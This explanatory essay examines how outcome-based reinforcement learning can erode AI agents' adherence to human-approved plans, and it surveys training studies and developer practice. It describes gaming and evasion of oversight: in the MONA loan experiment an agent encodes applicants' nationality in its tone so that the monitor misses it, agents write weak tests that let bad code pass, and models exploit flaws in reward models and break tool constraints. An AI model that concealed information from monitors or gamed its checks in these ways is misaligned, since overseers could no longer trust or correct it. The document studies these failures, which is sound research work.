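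Credit can also go to the wrong cause. *A Goal Without a Plan Is Just a Wish* (2025) points out that a capable executor can succeed despite a poor plan, and the plan then earns a high reward. A needless departure from the plan can earn undeserved credit in the same way.

Finally, the formula treats F and P as fixed, but training can change both. If a model gets enough practice at following plans, as the trained models in *HiPER* did, the cost may disappear before departures become common.

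### Evidence from training

A direct test would be to train an executor on outcomes alone and measure how closely it follows approved plans before and after training. Nobody appears to have published such a test, but the available studies test parts of the argument.

Some training ignores adherence to the plan, which supports the second step. *WebAnchor* (2026) trains an executor that is supposed to follow a plan, but gives it a reward of 1 if the final answer exactly matches the correct one and 0 otherwise. A run that finds the answer gets the same reward whether or not it follows the plan. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) suggests that developers so often reward or measure only results because a program can easily check the final output. Checking the process requires records of the agent's actions, which standard evaluations do not collect.

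The best-documented parallel to the third step involves the language that models reason in. DeepSeek-AI first trained a model, R1-Zero, by rewarding correct answers and a simple output format, without constraining the content of its reasoning. Its score on AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. But its chains of reasoning sometimes mixed English and Chinese, which made them hard to read.

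For the next model, R1, DeepSeek-AI added a reward equal to the share of words in the intended language. It tested this reward on a smaller, 7-billion-parameter model, which mixed languages more as training went on without the reward. Adding the reward kept language consistency stable, left mathematics scores about the same and slightly lowered coding scores. DeepSeek-AI accepted the loss because people prefer readable reasoning.

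In this example, outcome training eroded something people wanted, and a developer gave up some performance to keep it. It is only an analogy, since nobody had approved a plan for the reasoning. Language is also unusually easy to protect, because a program can count the words in every output. Checking whether an agent really investigated a bug before patching it is much harder.

The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes two coding models, covers a case closer to approved plans. It reports that reinforcement learning tends to make a model worse at following constraints in its instructions, such as limits on which tools it may use, unless training also supervises instruction following. In over half of the agentic tasks, the model earned no reward because it broke a constraint before any of its coding could count toward the reward. So a model can get worse at following constraints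 even when breaking them loses the reward. The developers added examples in which the model solved the task and also met extra requirements, and in their experiments this improved both instruction following and the share of coding tasks solved. A limit on tools is simpler than an ordered plan, though, so the result may not carry over to plans.

Rewarding adherence directly can also work. *AgentLTL* (2026) trained an agent with rewards for correct answers and for following rules about tool use. Compliance rose from 0.511 to 0.770 during training, and correctness rose from 0.296 to 0.728. Lu and colleagues rewarded adherence to the plan in the first of three training stages. Adherence rose during that stage and rose only slightly afterward. Neither result shows what would have happened if the developers had rewarded only outcomes from the start.

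### Following the steps while defeating their purpose

The clearest demonstration of erosion comes from an experiment in which the agent kept to the approved steps. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) had a version of Gemini 1.5 Flash decide on invented loan applications in two steps. It first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the applicant using only the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality.

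The researchers built the data so that the agent would earn more reward by breaking the rule. The right decision matched the applicant's nationality every time but matched their cash flow only 70% of the time. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent began to signal nationality through its tone. It described the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, then used that difference to make its decision.

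The monitor almost never objected. But when the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, the agent's score dropped sharply, so its decisions depended on nationality. A check that both steps had happened in the right order would have found nothing wrong. A penalty for getting caught does not seem to explain the concealment, because the agent behaved much the same when the researchers accidentally rewarded it for mentioning nationality.

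Farquhar and colleagues propose a training method called MONA that removes the incentive to coordinate steps in this way. It trains each step on that step's own reward plus an overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be later, so rewards from later steps have no effect on earlier ones. An agent trained this way reached roughly the best score possible without using nationality. It gave up the extra score that ordinary training had gained by evading the rule, as the rule's designers would want.

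In a second experiment, an agent wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary training led it to write correct but overly simple tests that poor code could pass. The MONA agent earned less reward in training, but its code did better on unseen, high-quality tests. An overseer who judged only by the training reward would have wrongly concluded that MONA lowered performance. Both experiments had only two steps. In the coding experiment, the researchers had told the model to write bad solutions at first so that training had room to improve it.

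The overseer's judgement must not depend on the outcomes of the agent's actions. Another version of the loan experiment based approval of each rewritten application on the loan decision a frozen copy of the model made after reading it, and the agent went back to signalling nationality. If approval serves as a training reward, approving the kinds of plan that have worked before therefore brings outcome pressure back. Overseers have an obvious reason to do this, because people are poor at predicting which plans will work, as Balepur and colleagues found.

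Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend their method for today's systems, where they would improve monitoring first. They expect the method to matter more for systems whose strategies people cannot evaluate. So their experiments show what such a trade-off looks like, but not that developers are already making it.

### Developers who remove planning steps

Developers can also abandon an approved way of working by changing the program around the model, without any training. In a 2026 engineering post, Anthropic describes a system for building complete applications. A planner turned a request of one to four sentences into a full specification. A second agent built the application one feature at a time, in stages called sprints, and an evaluator tested each sprint. Before each one, the builder and the evaluator agreed on the criteria for calling it finished. The specification for a retro game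 maker had 16 features spread over ten sprints, and one sprint had 27 criteria.

After Claude Opus 4.6 came out, the engineer removed the sprints, and the new model worked on a music-production program for more than two hours without them. The engineer kept the planner because without it the builder produced applications with fewer features. The engineer also kept the evaluator, but had it test the work only after the builder had finished a full version. The evaluator found, for example, that the record button did not capture any sound.

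So the better model led the engineer to stop dividing the work into small, separately checked pieces, but not to stop planning altogether. The engineer had earlier tried removing much more at once and could not match the original performance. The post describes different applications with and without sprints, so it does not measure how much the sprints would still have helped. The evaluator that had been approving the sprints was another agent, not a person.

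*The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that, for its newest models, Anthropic also removed over 80% of the standing instructions in its coding agent, Claude Code, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. The company moved the code review and verification instructions into separate files that the model can load when it needs them. An overseer who wanted every task verified would now depend more on the model choosing to load those files.

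OpenAI's guide to GPT-5.3-Codex similarly tells developers to remove any request for the model to communicate a plan at the start, because such requests can make it stop before finishing the work. The model can still plan, but it doesn't present a plan for a person to approve.

Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* explains that the program around a model contains assumptions about what the model cannot do alone, and that these go out of date as models improve. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) therefore advises developers to keep asking what they can stop doing.

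A plan can fail this test even if it does no harm. A developer who cares only about results and expense will drop a plan once its gain, P − F, is worth less than the time and tokens that planning takes. When the adherence cost is zero, the formula for training predicts no change in departures, but the developer still saves money by removing the plan. Results are also noisy. Detecting a loss of a point or so takes many repeated runs, so a change with no measurable loss may still cause a small one.

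Developers can also keep structure for reasons other than success. *Agent Harness Design* recommends special tools for actions that are hard to reverse, so that the program can ask the user before going ahead. Developers could keep an approved plan for a similar reason if they counted oversight as part of its value.

### Supervising steps without losing accuracy

One reply to the argument is that supervising the process need not lower performance. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato et al., 2022) found that feedback on the steps and feedback on the final answer produced similar rates of correct final answers. Getting the reasoning right as well required feedback on the steps or a reward model that imitated such feedback.

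In 2023, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI reported a stronger result. A reward model trained on judgements of individual steps picked out correct solutions to math problems much more reliably than one trained only on final answers. OpenAI suggested that supervising the process might improve both performance and alignment, but did not know whether the result would hold outside mathematics.

The method did not become standard for training reasoning. DeepSeek-AI chose not to use learned reward models for reasoning tasks, whether they judged steps or outcomes. It had seen models exploit flaws in these reward models during large-scale training, and retraining the reward models took a lot of resources. R1-Zero's large gains came instead from fixed rules that checked its final answers and format.

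Training on outcomes can improve some skills that overseers need. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models to judge other models' work and rewarded only their final verdicts. The trained models also became better at finding the first mistake in that work. On records of agents' actions, two reasoning models improved by 4.5 and 5.4 percentage points, though the gains were smaller and less consistent than in mathematics. Agents often fail because they leave something out, and then no single step is clearly wrong.

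The type of training matters too. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) analyses Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each possible next step. When only outcomes were rewarded, all the estimates for a given goal became the same, so they gave no guidance on which step to take next. Rewarding each step fixed this. The problem does not affect policy-gradient methods such as DeepSeek-AI's.

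These results concern whether each step is valid, which is a weaker requirement than following an approved plan. A math solution can take a route that no overseer expected and still earn full marks for its process. An executor following a plan has to take the approved route, so it can lose performance even if every step it would have chosen on its own is sound.

### When outcome pressure favors the plan

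When following a plan improves success, rewarding success should strengthen adherence to the plan. Liu and colleagues found that periodically reminding coding agents of their plan could reduce violations and improve success. But they also found that agents did worse with a poor plan than with no plan, so whether rewarding success strengthens or weakens adherence depends on which plan the overseers approve.

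Developers can use this by training the planner as well. *A Goal Without a Plan Is Just a Wish* has a stronger and a weaker executor attempt each task with and without the plan, and rewards the planner for how much the plan improves their performance. This in effect trains the planner to make the adherence cost negative. A person would still have to be willing to approve the resulting plans.

An executor can become less likely to follow a plan on particular tasks even when the plan helps on average. Suppose that, out of 100 tasks, following a plan turns 15 failures into successes, turns 7 successes into failures and doesn't change the other 78 outcomes. The plan's adherence cost is −8 points. If the executor learns a single departure rate for all tasks, with β = 0.05, that rate falls from 5% to about 1%.

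An executor that can tell the tasks apart learns instead to depart from the plan on nearly all of the 7 tasks that the plan would spoil and almost never on the 15 that it rescues. On the other 78, the executor has no reason to change, so it still departs 5% of the time. Overall, departures rise to about 11%, even though the plan helps on about twice as many tasks as it harms.
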